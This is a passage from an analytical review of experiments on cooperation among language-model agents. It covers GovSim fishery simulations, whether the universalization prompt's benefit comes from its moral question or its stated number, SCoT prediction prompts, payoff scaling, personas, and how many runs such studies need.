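| Sustainable action | Choose its own harvest, with no discussion | 0.92 |
| Threshold with assumption | Find the largest sustainable harvest per agent, given that all take the same | 0.76 |
| Threshold with beliefs | Find the same number without that assumption | 0.82 |

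Piatti and colleagues interpret the last result as evidence that models do better if they can form beliefs about other agents. This would support prompting models for predictions, but the test hardly measures such beliefs. In the fishery, the model has to give the largest catch per fisherman that would let the lake return to its current level when the remaining fish double. This is the previous test's question without the sentence about equal catches, and the correct answer is the same. A model that predicts greedy partners, and so answers that each fisherman can safely take very little, gets no credit. To score well, a model has to assume that everyone takes an equal share, which is closer to universalizing than to predicting.

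The test with the highest R² also explains little, because its prompt is nearly the same as the one an agent gets before its first harvest. A model that overfishes in the test will probably overfish in the simulation too. Even the best model chose a sustainable harvest in only about 30% of the test's problems.

A correlation across models also doesn't show what a prompt would do to any one of them. GPT-4o differs from Llama-2-7B in training, arithmetic ability, and how well it follows long instructions. All four tests correlate with survival, as they would if generally better models scored higher on every test and also survived longer. The data points are few, many of the models come from the same families, and most survive for about one month, so the fitted line depends heavily on a handful of stronger models. To find out whether asking for beliefs helps, researchers would have to run the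 same model with and without the request.

Some models could work out the limit but did not stay within it. Llama-3-70B found the threshold in 97 to 100% of problems when it could assume equal harvests, but without the universalization sentence it destroyed the resource in the first month of every run. Claude 3 Opus solved 99% of the pollution problems even without that assumption, but still ruined the river in the first month of every run. Models in two-player games show the same failure to act on what they can work out.

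Other models didn't know the limit. The table compares four models in the fishery.

| Model | Threshold found, given equal harvests | Sustainable harvest chosen alone | Survival time without the sentence | Survival time with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 4% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30% | 5% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9% | 0% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

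The sentence may have helped these models in different ways. Llama-3-70B could already calculate the limit, so the sentence probably prompted it to use the limit. Claude 3 Haiku could rarely calculate it, so the sentence probably helped by supplying the number. With the sentence, Haiku's agents caught 109 tons each, almost as much as GPT-4o's. Llama-2-13B gained nothing, perhaps because it couldn't apply the number.

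Piatti and colleagues don't report results for a prompt that asks the question without giving the number, or one that gives the number without mentioning everyone, so their results can't separate the effects of the question and the number. A later replication by Silverio et al. (2026), *Reproducibility Study*, attributes most of the gain to the number.

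## Is it the moral question or the number in the prompt that helps?

Some later work treats the GovSim result as an effect of moral reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), for example, describes the prompt as making models ask the Kantian question "What if everybody does that?" and doesn't mention that the prompt also contained a harvest limit. Either the question or the limit could have made the groups last longer.

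### Two explanations of the same gain

Piatti and colleagues illustrate the moral explanation with a naive model whose policy is to take as many fish as it can. If it considers the effect of all five fishermen doing the same, it will conclude that the lake would collapse. This reasoning doesn't require an exact limit.

The other explanation is that an agent reads the number 10 and answers 10, without needing to imagine the other fishermen or care about the lake. In that case, the words "if everyone" mainly clarify that the limit applies to each fisherman, not to the whole group.

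If the benefit comes from the number, models should survive longer with the sentence even when they can't calculate the limit themselves. Six of the models in the original fishery experiment found the limit in at most 17% of test problems, even when told to assume equal catches. With the sentence, they still survived 4.3 months longer on average. The test may underestimate their ability, because its printed question doesn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, whereas the harvest prompt does, but most of them probably couldn't have worked out the limit during play.

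However, a group can survive longer even if it does not know the exact limit. If five fishermen take 20 tons each, they empty the lake in the first month, before they have had a chance to talk. If they take 15 tons each, 25 tons remain and double to 50, so the group can discuss the problem and recover. A vague worry about everyone being greedy could therefore help the group survive many more months.

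Including a safe number somewhere in the prompt is also not enough. The standard rules already include an example in which the five fishermen catch 30 of 90 tons, or 6 tons each, and the lake grows back to 100. Most models that read this example still emptied the lake. If the number in the universalization sentence is what helps, it probably helps because the sentence presents it as the limit for the current month.

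### A replication with the same sentence

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, repeated part of the experiment, testing eight of the original models and four others in the fishery. According to its methods section, each model had three runs with the sentence and three without, although a caption refers to a "single-run approach".

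The original study tested universalization in all three versions, and the fishery showed the largest average gain. The replicators chose the fishery partly because they mistakenly believed that universalization had been tested only there, so their replication covers the most favorable case. The table gives average survival times in months.

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
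| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini (new) | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (new) | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (new) | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (new) | 1.0 | 7.7 |

In this scenario, survival time rose by 10 months for both Llama-3 models and by 11 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The Llama-2 models gained nothing, and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already survived the full year without help. But because Curvo and colleagues used the original sentence, their results don't show which part of it works.

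Without the sentence, GPT-4o-mini's five agents took exactly 20 tons each and emptied the lake. With it, they took exactly 10 tons each in every month of every run, as GPT-4 Turbo's agents had in the original study. One would expect this from an agent that copies the number.

It doesn't rule out the other explanation, though. Twenty tons is an equal share of the whole lake, so GPT-4o-mini may already have accounted for what everyone would take, but not for the fish that must remain to reproduce. Asking what would happen if everyone took 20 tons might have been enough to reveal the mistake.

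#### Errors in the published results

The text and tables are inconsistent about Qwen2.5-7B. According to the table, its survival time rose from 1.0 to 7.7 months, and the reported spread fits three runs of 12, 10 and 1 months. But according to the text, it performed worse with the sentence than without it. The results for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B also differ: it survived half the simulation according to the text, but 2.3 months according to the table. Somebody may have confused the two models, but that would not explain why the text reports a decline.

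Some of the reported catches are also impossible. A group that empties a lake of 100 tons in one month can't average more than 20 tons per agent, yet the paper lists averages of 26 to 33 tons for five models that, without the sentence, survived only one month. The survival times are more trustworthy because they broadly agree with the original study.

#### When partners supply the number

Curvo and colleagues also mixed GPT-4o-mini with stronger models, without using the universalization sentence. A group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived all twelve months in every run.

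In one published conversation from such a group, the GPT-4o-mini agent had taken 20 tons in the first month and the others 10 each. One of the DeepSeek-V3 agents proposed a limit of 10 tons per person, explaining that the 50 tons left would double to 100. The next month, the GPT-4o-mini agent took 10. Its partners had given it both a number and a reason that involved everyone, as the prompt does, so this example also doesn't show which of the two helped.

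Such advice comes only after the first harvest, which may be too late. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the runs lasted 3, 4 and 12 months. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed almost immediately. Stronger partners did not guarantee survival, since runs with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four GPT-4 Turbo agents lasted only 3.7 months on average. The universalization sentence has the advantage of reaching every agent before anyone fishes.

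The same researchers tried a cultural cue without a number. They translated the fishery instructions into Japanese, reasoning that Japanese text might reflect a culture that values group harmony and so encourage cooperation. With GPT-4o-mini, the fishery still collapsed in the first month. This is weak evidence against moral prompts, because translating the instructions gives the agents nothing new to consider.

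### Taking out the trash

Curvo and colleagues also tested an inverted "trash" version of the simulation, in which agents share a house where trash accumulates and decide each month how much to remove. Removing trash takes an agent's time and resources, but the house becomes unlivable if the trash reaches 100 units. The researchers describe this version as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. They gave the agents neither a limit nor a universalization sentence.

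Without the universalization sentence, the fish stock collapsed within two months for Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini. In the trash version, these five models kept the house livable for twelve months in every run. Llama-2-7B lasted 11 months on average and Mistral-7B lasted 8, while Qwen2.5-0.5B failed at once. For most of these models, changing the story helped at least as much as adding the universalization sentence did in the fishery.

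The researchers explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. But loss aversion would not necessarily help here, since it could lead an agent either to leave trash to avoid losing time or to remove it to avoid losing the house.

A simpler explanation is that some models tend to choose large numbers. An agent that names too large a number in the fishery helps destroy the lake, while a large number in the house removes more trash, which can't cause a collapse. Careless answers are therefore much more dangerous in the fishery, even if the two versions share the same arithmetic.

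Llama-2's results support this explanation. In the original study, the 7B and 13B versions almost never found the sustainable limit, and in both studies they gained little or nothing when the prompt supplied it. Yet they kept the house livable for almost the whole year. It seems unlikely that this came from a new ability to manage a shared resource.

Habit is probably only one factor. The agents in the house discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake, perhaps because the training text contains many conversations about sharing chores. They also changed their effort more erratically from month to month. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 agents had agreed to remove at least 15 units each but removed only 7 to 14. In the conversation that followed, they lowered the minimum to 12 and asked one person at a time to remove 5 extra.

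The trash version makes the original gain harder to interpret, although it doesn't test universalization. If a different story can raise a model's result from one month to twelve, the added sentence could also have changed the model's usual answer without leading it to reason about everyone's behavior.

### Testing numbers against ethical prompts

Silverio et al. addressed the question most directly by rerunning GovSim with recent small open models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and several models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They confirmed that the universalization prompt improves performance, but after further analysis they attributed the improvement mainly to the numerical instructions rather than the principle of universalization.

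The researchers then tried prompts based on a wider set of ideas about social reasoning. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. This is the best available evidence that a model can get most of the benefit without a moral principle.

This account is based on the paper's abstract, which does not include the prompt wordings, scores or number of runs. The abstract also doesn't specify whether any agents received the limit without a mention of everyone, or the question about everyone without the limit. It uses the word "primarily" to describe the contribution of the numbers, so the principle may also have had a smaller effect.

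An abstract ethical prompt may also fail for reasons other than the missing number. An instruction to act for the good of all, for instance, includes nothing about fish, reproduction or next month. Asking how many fish would be left if all five agents took the planned amount is much more specific, even without a stated limit. Silverio et al. emphasize how much a prompt's specificity matters, so their comparison is stronger evidence against vague appeals to ethics than against a concrete universalization question.

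The answer may also depend on the model. A small model that is bad at arithmetic benefits more from being given a limit than a model that can calculate one. But size isn't the only factor. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with about 14 billion parameters, reached a sustainable equilibrium, contrary to the original claim that only the largest models can. A model trained to reason at length may not need either the number or the moral question.

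### Is the number part of universalizing?

A defender of the moral explanation could object that the number can't sensibly be separated from the principle, because anyone who asks what would happen if everyone fished like them has to work out how much fishing the lake can sustain. The sentence in GovSim gives the agent the result of this calculation, but the agent may still reason morally about it.

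Levine and colleagues also stated their lake's limit, but they kept it the same while changing how many vacationers wanted to use the hook, so they could attribute the change in people's judgments to universalizing. In GovSim, the supposition and the limit always appeared together.

An agent can stay below 10 tons without thinking about what would happen if every agent took more, just as a driver can obey a speed limit without thinking about what would happen if everyone drove faster. In GovSim, the experimenters worked out the limit, and they had to imagine all five agents taking the same amount to do so.

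The objection is more convincing for models that can calculate the limit themselves. In two of their skill tests, Piatti and colleagues asked models for the same limit with and without the assumption of equal catches. Comparing the scores shows whether the assumption alone makes the calculation easier. The table gives some of the models' shares of correct answers in the fishery.

| Model | Without the assumption | With the assumption |
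|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 61% |
| Qwen-72B | 28% | 67% |
| Qwen-110B | 66% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71% | 98% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |

Supposing that everyone acts alike can help a model find the limit. Across all the models tested, it raised average accuracy from 35 to 50% in the fishery and from 24 to 33% in the pasture, but only from 35 to 36% in the pollution version. Part of the improvement may come from a clearer question, since "the maximum each fisherman can catch" has no single answer if the fishermen may catch different amounts.

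Llama-3-70B could calculate the limit but rarely stayed within it when choosing its own catch. A question about everyone's catch might be enough to make it do the calculation. Claude 3 Haiku would probably need to be given the number. Without it, the model might only guess how much to reduce its catch.

### The missing comparison

Researchers could separate the two explanations with a 2×2 design, in which the prompt includes the number, the mention of everyone, both, or neither. The bottom-right wording below paraphrases the original sentence, and the other three are examples.

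| | No number | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **No mention of everyone** | The standard prompt, with nothing added | A sustainable catch for you this month is 10 tons. |
| **Everyone** | How many fish would be left if all five of you caught as much as you plan to? | If everyone catches more than 10 tons, the lake will shrink next month. |

Piatti et al. and Curvo et al. ran only the standard prompt and the full sentence. Silverio et al. must have done more than this to attribute the gain to the numbers, but it is unclear from the paper's abstract whether they ran either of the other two combinations in this form. Their abstract ethical prompts are the closest to a prompt that mentions everyone without a number.

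Suppose a model survives one month with the standard prompt and twelve with the full sentence. If it also survives twelve months with the number alone but only one with the question alone, the number explains the gain. If those two results are reversed, the question explains it. If neither works alone, the model needs both.

It is also possible that the number alone and the question alone each produce twelve months. The usual calculation would then be misleading. It averages the effect of adding the number without the question (11 months) and with the question (0 months), which gives 5.5 months, and the question gets the same figure. Each part would seem to contribute half of the gain, even though either would be enough by itself. The simulation's limit of twelve months would hide any further benefit of combining them.

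Researchers could partly avoid this problem by measuring how much each agent tries to catch in the first month, when no one has spoken yet and the choice depends only on the prompt. This would also show whether an agent moved to exactly 10 tons or merely took less than before. They could run the test by adding each of the four prompts to the problems in which Piatti and colleagues had models choose a catch alone, which would take much less computation than the full simulation.

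To test whether an agent thinks through the supposition or copies the number, the experimenters could also tell it that the lake will shrink if everyone catches more than 15 tons. For a full lake this is true but misleading, because the lake already shrinks above 10 tons each. An agent that copies the number would take 15 tons, while one that thinks it through would take less, because if all five took 15, the remaining 25 tons would grow back to only 50.

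## Do the gains hold across wordings, payoffs and newer models?

Most experiments with SCoT and universalization used models from 2022 to 2024, usually with a single wording of the added text. The gains could disappear with newer models, or depend on details such as the size of the payoffs. Researchers have rerun SCoT with models from 2025, but only in two competitive games. There appears to be no published rerun in the Battle of the Sexes or the Prisoner's Dilemma with models from 2025 or 2026. For universalization, the newest models tested seem to be small open ones from around the start of 2025, in the replication by Silverio et al. The other recent evidence is indirect, because it measures how much cooperation changes in experiments where nobody asks a model to predict anything.

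### SCoT with models from 2025

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek chat model with SCoT. Each model played 150 rounds of the inspection game as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and anticipated how the employee would react to the employer's choices. The table gives the average payoff per round, which was about 27 for people.

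| Model | Plain prompt | SCoT | Predictions with SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | – |

All three models earned much more with SCoT, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than a coin toss, so accurate forecasts can't explain the other two models' gains. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round and changed its choice in only 0.4% of them, which makes an employee easy to catch. With SCoT, it changed its choice in 39% of rounds. The prompt may have helped mainly by making the models less predictable. That helps against an inspector, but in the Battle of the Sexes players do better when their partner can predict them.

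It is also unclear whether the model or a program chose the moves. According to the methods section, the model made a prediction and then chose a move. But a figure caption describes the prediction as being "used to select the corresponding rational choice", which could mean that a program worked out the best response. In the original SCoT, the model did both in two successive prompts, according to *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026). If a program chose the moves in the rerun, the model did not have to act on its own prediction, which is the step where many models fail.

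DeepSeek also played a disguised version of Rock, Paper, Scissors against programs with three levels of sophistication. SCoT did not detectably change DeepSeek's average score, but the score fell more slowly as opponents became more sophisticated, by 0.12 points per level instead of 0.23. SCoT must therefore have lowered DeepSeek's score against the simplest program by about as much as it raised the score against the most sophisticated one.

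Sohail and colleagues didn't prompt GPT-5 with SCoT because the model already reasons before answering. Without SCoT, GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the inspection game and more than people in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Both games reward outplaying an opponent, so neither result shows whether SCoT makes newer models cooperate.

### The same game with larger or smaller numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best responses unchanged, so in theory it shouldn't affect play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this on five commercial models, each playing a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimize. Both players got 2 if they both cooperated and 6 if they both defected. If only one cooperated, that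 player got 10 and the other got 0. The researchers multiplied these numbers by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the language, gave each player a one-line persona, and ran 10,000 games in total. None of the prompts asked a model to predict its partner's move.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
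| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates, so the researchers shuffled the payoff labels among the games 2,000 times. For every model, well under 1% of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one.

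When GPT-4 played with people, SCoT raised joint cooperation by roughly 6 percentage points, less than the smallest range in the table. Both groups of participants faced the same payoffs, so the size of the numbers can't explain the difference between the groups, but the gain might well change with other payoffs. The largest changes occurred where the penalties were fractions, while switching from ordinary whole numbers to very large ones had no consistent effect. Since most experiments use small whole numbers, their results may be more comparable than Grok's range suggests.

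The models often moved in opposite directions. Averaging all five shrinks the range to 15.4 points, which is smaller than three of the individual ranges. An average gain from a prediction prompt could hide similar differences, as the average gain from universalization did in GovSim, where some groups gained eleven months and others gained none.

Within each model, the effect of payoff size was about twice as large in some prompt languages as in others, and the language with the most cooperation differed from model to model. Some of these differences may come from a contradiction in the Arabic and Chinese translations, which listed penalties but told the model to maximize its reward.

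*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, tested three older models in two languages and at three payoff sizes, with 40 games per setting. It also had no prediction prompt. The researchers trained a program to recognize strategies such as tit for tat, then applied it to game records from FAIRGAME, a software framework for running such experiments. They report that language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model, and that agents defected more near the end of games.

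These results call for caution, partly because the 2025 paper describes its game inconsistently. It says the numbers are payoffs and 10 is the best result, but then the option it labels as cooperation would be defection. The label is correct only if the numbers are penalties, as Han and colleagues say they are. Strategy labels are also less informative than they look, since about 95% of the games labeled tit for tat in the 2026 study did not exactly match any of the four textbook strategies the researchers considered.

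### Differences between models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models differed little in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer was the best predictor of a model's cooperation, but the relationship wasn't stable. Over four generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. The paper's abstract mentions no prediction prompt, but these changes suggest that a developer's next model may start from a very different cooperation rate than the model on which researchers tested such a prompt.

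Two other studies provide baselines of this kind. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) measured how readily leading models cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when the prompt avoids the game's usual language. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game and taking 75% of the resource. There, the choice of model affected play more than the game version or prompt type did.

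Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four recent models to write complete strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of choosing single moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt. A simulation then started with four players of each type, and higher-scoring players spread until only one type remained. With a direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies took over in 53% of runs. They took over in 45% when the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and in 70% when the model criticized and rewrote its own strategies.

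For Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewriting lowered the share from 49% to 39%, so extra reflection does not favor cooperation in every model. However, the model was reflecting on the strategy's quality and was not asked to predict a partner. The 500 runs behind each figure reused the same 75 strategies. They measure random variation in the simulation well, but not how much the result would change if the model wrote a new set of strategies.

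### Instructions that backfire

The personas in Han and colleagues' experiment show that an instruction's effect can vary widely, which makes a high or low starting rate matter more. Half of the players read "You are cooperative" and the other half read "You are selfish". The table gives the first group's cooperation rate minus the second's, in percentage points.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
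|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

With the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when called selfish, as expected, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more. The researchers don't know why. The models may have taken a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation to be one who helps the police, which would mean betraying the other suspect. That might explain the results for Qwen and Grok, but not why Claude and Gemini changed direction with the size of the penalties.

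The cooperative persona raised Gemini's cooperation by 22 points with ordinary payoffs but cut it by 46 points when the payoffs were small fractions, so a researcher who tested only ordinary payoffs might recommend it. This reversal is a stronger reason for caution about prediction prompts than the changes in the baseline. Nobody has checked whether SCoT has a similar weakness.

More elaborate personas have had smaller effects. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave four small open models 20 invented characters, such as a forgiving shopkeeper or a cynic. The agents played 15 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini. The players talked before each choice, but the agents were not asked to predict their partner's moves. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Two of the models cooperated steadily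 at both temperature settings, while the other two varied more.

Characters built around kindness or duty cooperated most consistently, and "analytical" ones were more likely to exploit their partner. But only two characters were analytical. The 160 sessions allow one for each combination of character, model and temperature, so the analytical result comes from 16 sessions. Every agent also had a character, so there was no comparison with a plain prompt.

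### Do models adjust to their partners?

A prediction can improve play only if the model's choice depends on it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

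When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models gave about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also gave when the risk was zero, although this only cost them money. The researchers then placed one model among five scripted partners. The model does best by giving nothing if the partners never give, because the group can't reach the target, or if they always give 4, because the group reaches it without the model. The table shows how many units each model gave before and after the point when no further contribution could change the outcome.

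| Model | Partners always give 4: before | After | Partners never give: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.3 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

The models reacted to their partners. For four of them, the type of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk and its interaction with the partner explained at most 5%. But no model consistently contributed the amount that would have earned it the most. Models played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all of those the best plan happened to be the equal share.

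Huynh and colleagues did not test a prediction prompt, but their table suggests where one could help. Contributions made before the outcome was settled may reflect uncertainty about the partners' moves. Claude could have saved up to 14 units by predicting that its partners would always give 4. No prediction could justify the 16 units Grok gave after the target had been met, but an arithmetic mistake might explain them, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

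Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when asked in a separate prompt which of two plans paid more, but they still contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk. Stating a goal in the prompt had a much larger effect, at least at zero risk. There, Claude contributed 18.0 units with neutral wording and 0.3 when the prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered. Gemini's contribution fell from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok's barely changed.

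Rewording alone often made little difference in this game. Two rewordings and a temperature of zero moved the average contributions of the four models other than Grok by about one unit or less. With the second rewording, however, Grok's average fell from 35.1 to 20.6. GPT-4's failure to take turns also looks stable, since it persisted through every change of wording that Akata and colleagues tried.

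### GovSim with recent models

In the original GovSim fishery, 16 of 80 runs without the universalization sentence lasted the full year. Recent models seem to do much better. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a modified fishery, five times each. In the standard version, where the agents could talk but not make binding rules, the runs lasted 9.97 of 12 rounds on average, and 29 of 40 reached the end.

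The two sets of runs are not directly comparable. Rehm's agents each need seven fish per round, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings leaves the game for good. This leaves fewer agents fishing the lake, so a run can reach the end because some of them starved. By the stricter standard of lasting all twelve rounds with nobody starving, 21 of the 40 runs succeeded, which is still a better result than most models achieved in 2024.

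Two other recent studies use GovSim, but neither was designed to measure what the universalization sentence adds. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks at relationships among the agents, using GPT-4.1 and three other models. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the conversations and the universalization sentence to see how agents coordinate without them.

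#### No room to improve

A prompt can add little to survival when groups already do well without it, because the simulation stops after twelve months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 survived all twelve months in the fishery without help, so the universalization sentence could not increase their measured survival, however much it changed their reasoning. In Rehm's standard version, groups survived an average of 9.97 months, which leaves room for a gain of only 2.03. Even a prompt that kept every group going to the end would therefore appear about half as effective as the universalization sentence did in the original study, where the average gain was about four months.

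Cooperation rates also vary with payoff size. Grok cooperated in 91% of rounds at one payoff size and 27% at another, so a prompt could raise its cooperation rate by at most 9 percentage points in the first case and 73 in the second.

An effect that doesn't show up in survival can still show up in a measure with more room to improve, such as the size of the catch, as it did for GPT-4o's fishermen. In Rehm's standard version, average efficiency was 66.7%, so a better prompt could still increase the catch considerably.

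Researchers can also make the game harder, but then the sentence may no longer be good advice. In Rehm's harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a harvest of only 28 fish per round, or 5.6 for each of the five agents, who each need 7. If they all kept to that limit, they would eventually starve unless the group had saved enough earlier.

### How many runs would be enough?

The original GovSim experiments used five runs per condition, which can be enough to establish a very large effect. If the runs are independent and the prompt has no effect, the probability of a split as extreme as zero survivals in five without it and five in five with it is 0.8%. But an increase from two survivals to four could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Even when a group survives all five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true survival rate extends down to 48%.

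Those experiments also used temperature zero, so the runs may not be independent, and five identical runs give no more information than one. The runs sometimes differ because the simulation has random elements and the computation can vary slightly, but they all start from the same prompt. Huynh and colleagues warn that identical results in ten games don't prove that a model always plays this way.

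Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a prompt raises cooperation from 50% to 60%, and each run yields one independent decision. A standard formula for the number of runs needed with each prompt is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two cooperation rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 0.5 and 0.6, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 runs with each prompt and 770 in total.

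A ten-round game provides ten decisions, but they influence one another, so they give less information than ten independent ones. If a study would need n independent decisions, and r is the correlation between decisions in the same game, it needs n × (1 + 9r)/10 games.

| Correlation between rounds | Games needed with each prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 (every round is independent) | 39 |
| 0.5 | 212 |
| 1 (every round repeats the first) | 385 |

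SCoT raised joint cooperation with human partners by about 6 points. By this calculation, detecting a rise of that size would take 109 games per prompt if the rounds were independent, and 595 if their correlation were 0.5. Akata and colleagues had about 98 games per prompt, so their result depends heavily on how the analysis treated repeated rounds. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using the whole game as the unit when they calculated their margins of error.

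Even a large difference can be uncertain, as in Rehm's study. When the agents could write and vote on their own rules, the share of runs that lasted to the end with nobody starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, with 40 runs in each condition. The p value was 0.035, or 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons.

Testing whether a gain is the same for two wordings takes even more data, because the researcher has to compare two differences. With cooperation rates near 50% and one decision per run, each of the four groups needs nearly 800 runs to detect that one gain is 10 points larger than the other. A researcher who tests only two wordings also learns little about the others a user might write. If the gain varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, a researcher would need about 18 wordings to reliably detect an average gain of 10 points, even with unlimited games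 for each.

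## Can thinking more about others make agents less cooperative?

In several experiments, models cooperated less after they had reasoned about a game or received more precise information about the other player. Sometimes cooperating less earns a model more, as when it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that always cooperates. In other cases, everyone ended up worse off, including the model that had done the reasoning.

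### Two facts about the same partner

Akata and colleagues found an early example with GPT-4. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the scripted partner defected in round 1, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. To check whether GPT-4 had missed the partner's return to cooperation, the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. When they told it instead that the partner sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating.

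The table shows what different ways of playing earn against this partner. Akata and colleagues don't report in which round GPT-4 resumed cooperating, so the third row is only an illustration.

| GPT-4's moves | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in every round | 95 | 5 |
| Cooperates in round 1, then always defects | 90 | 10 |
| Cooperates in round 1, defects in round 2, then cooperates | 74 | 74 |
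| Cooperates in every round | 72 | 82 |

The first fact is a forecast of all the partner's future moves. "Otherwise cooperate" implies that the partner won't retaliate, so defecting throughout earns the most.

The second fact helps to interpret a past move but doesn't settle what the partner will do next. If the defection was an accident, it is only weak evidence that the partner will defect again, and the partner may well return cooperation. Forgiving such a partner can earn more points. When two players both copy each other's last move, a single accidental defection makes them take turns exploiting each other, and each earns an average of 5 points per round instead of 8 until one of them overlooks a defection.

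GPT-4's actual partner was a script that would have cooperated anyway, so GPT-4 lost points by forgiving it, and the more cooperative prompt produced the lower score. In the earlier research where the same hint made people more forgiving, the games had no fixed end, so there was more time to benefit from restored cooperation. GPT-4 answered with a single token, so we can't tell whether it considered any of this. It may have just responded to the word "mistake" as people in its training text usually do.

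### Reading a model's belief while it reasons

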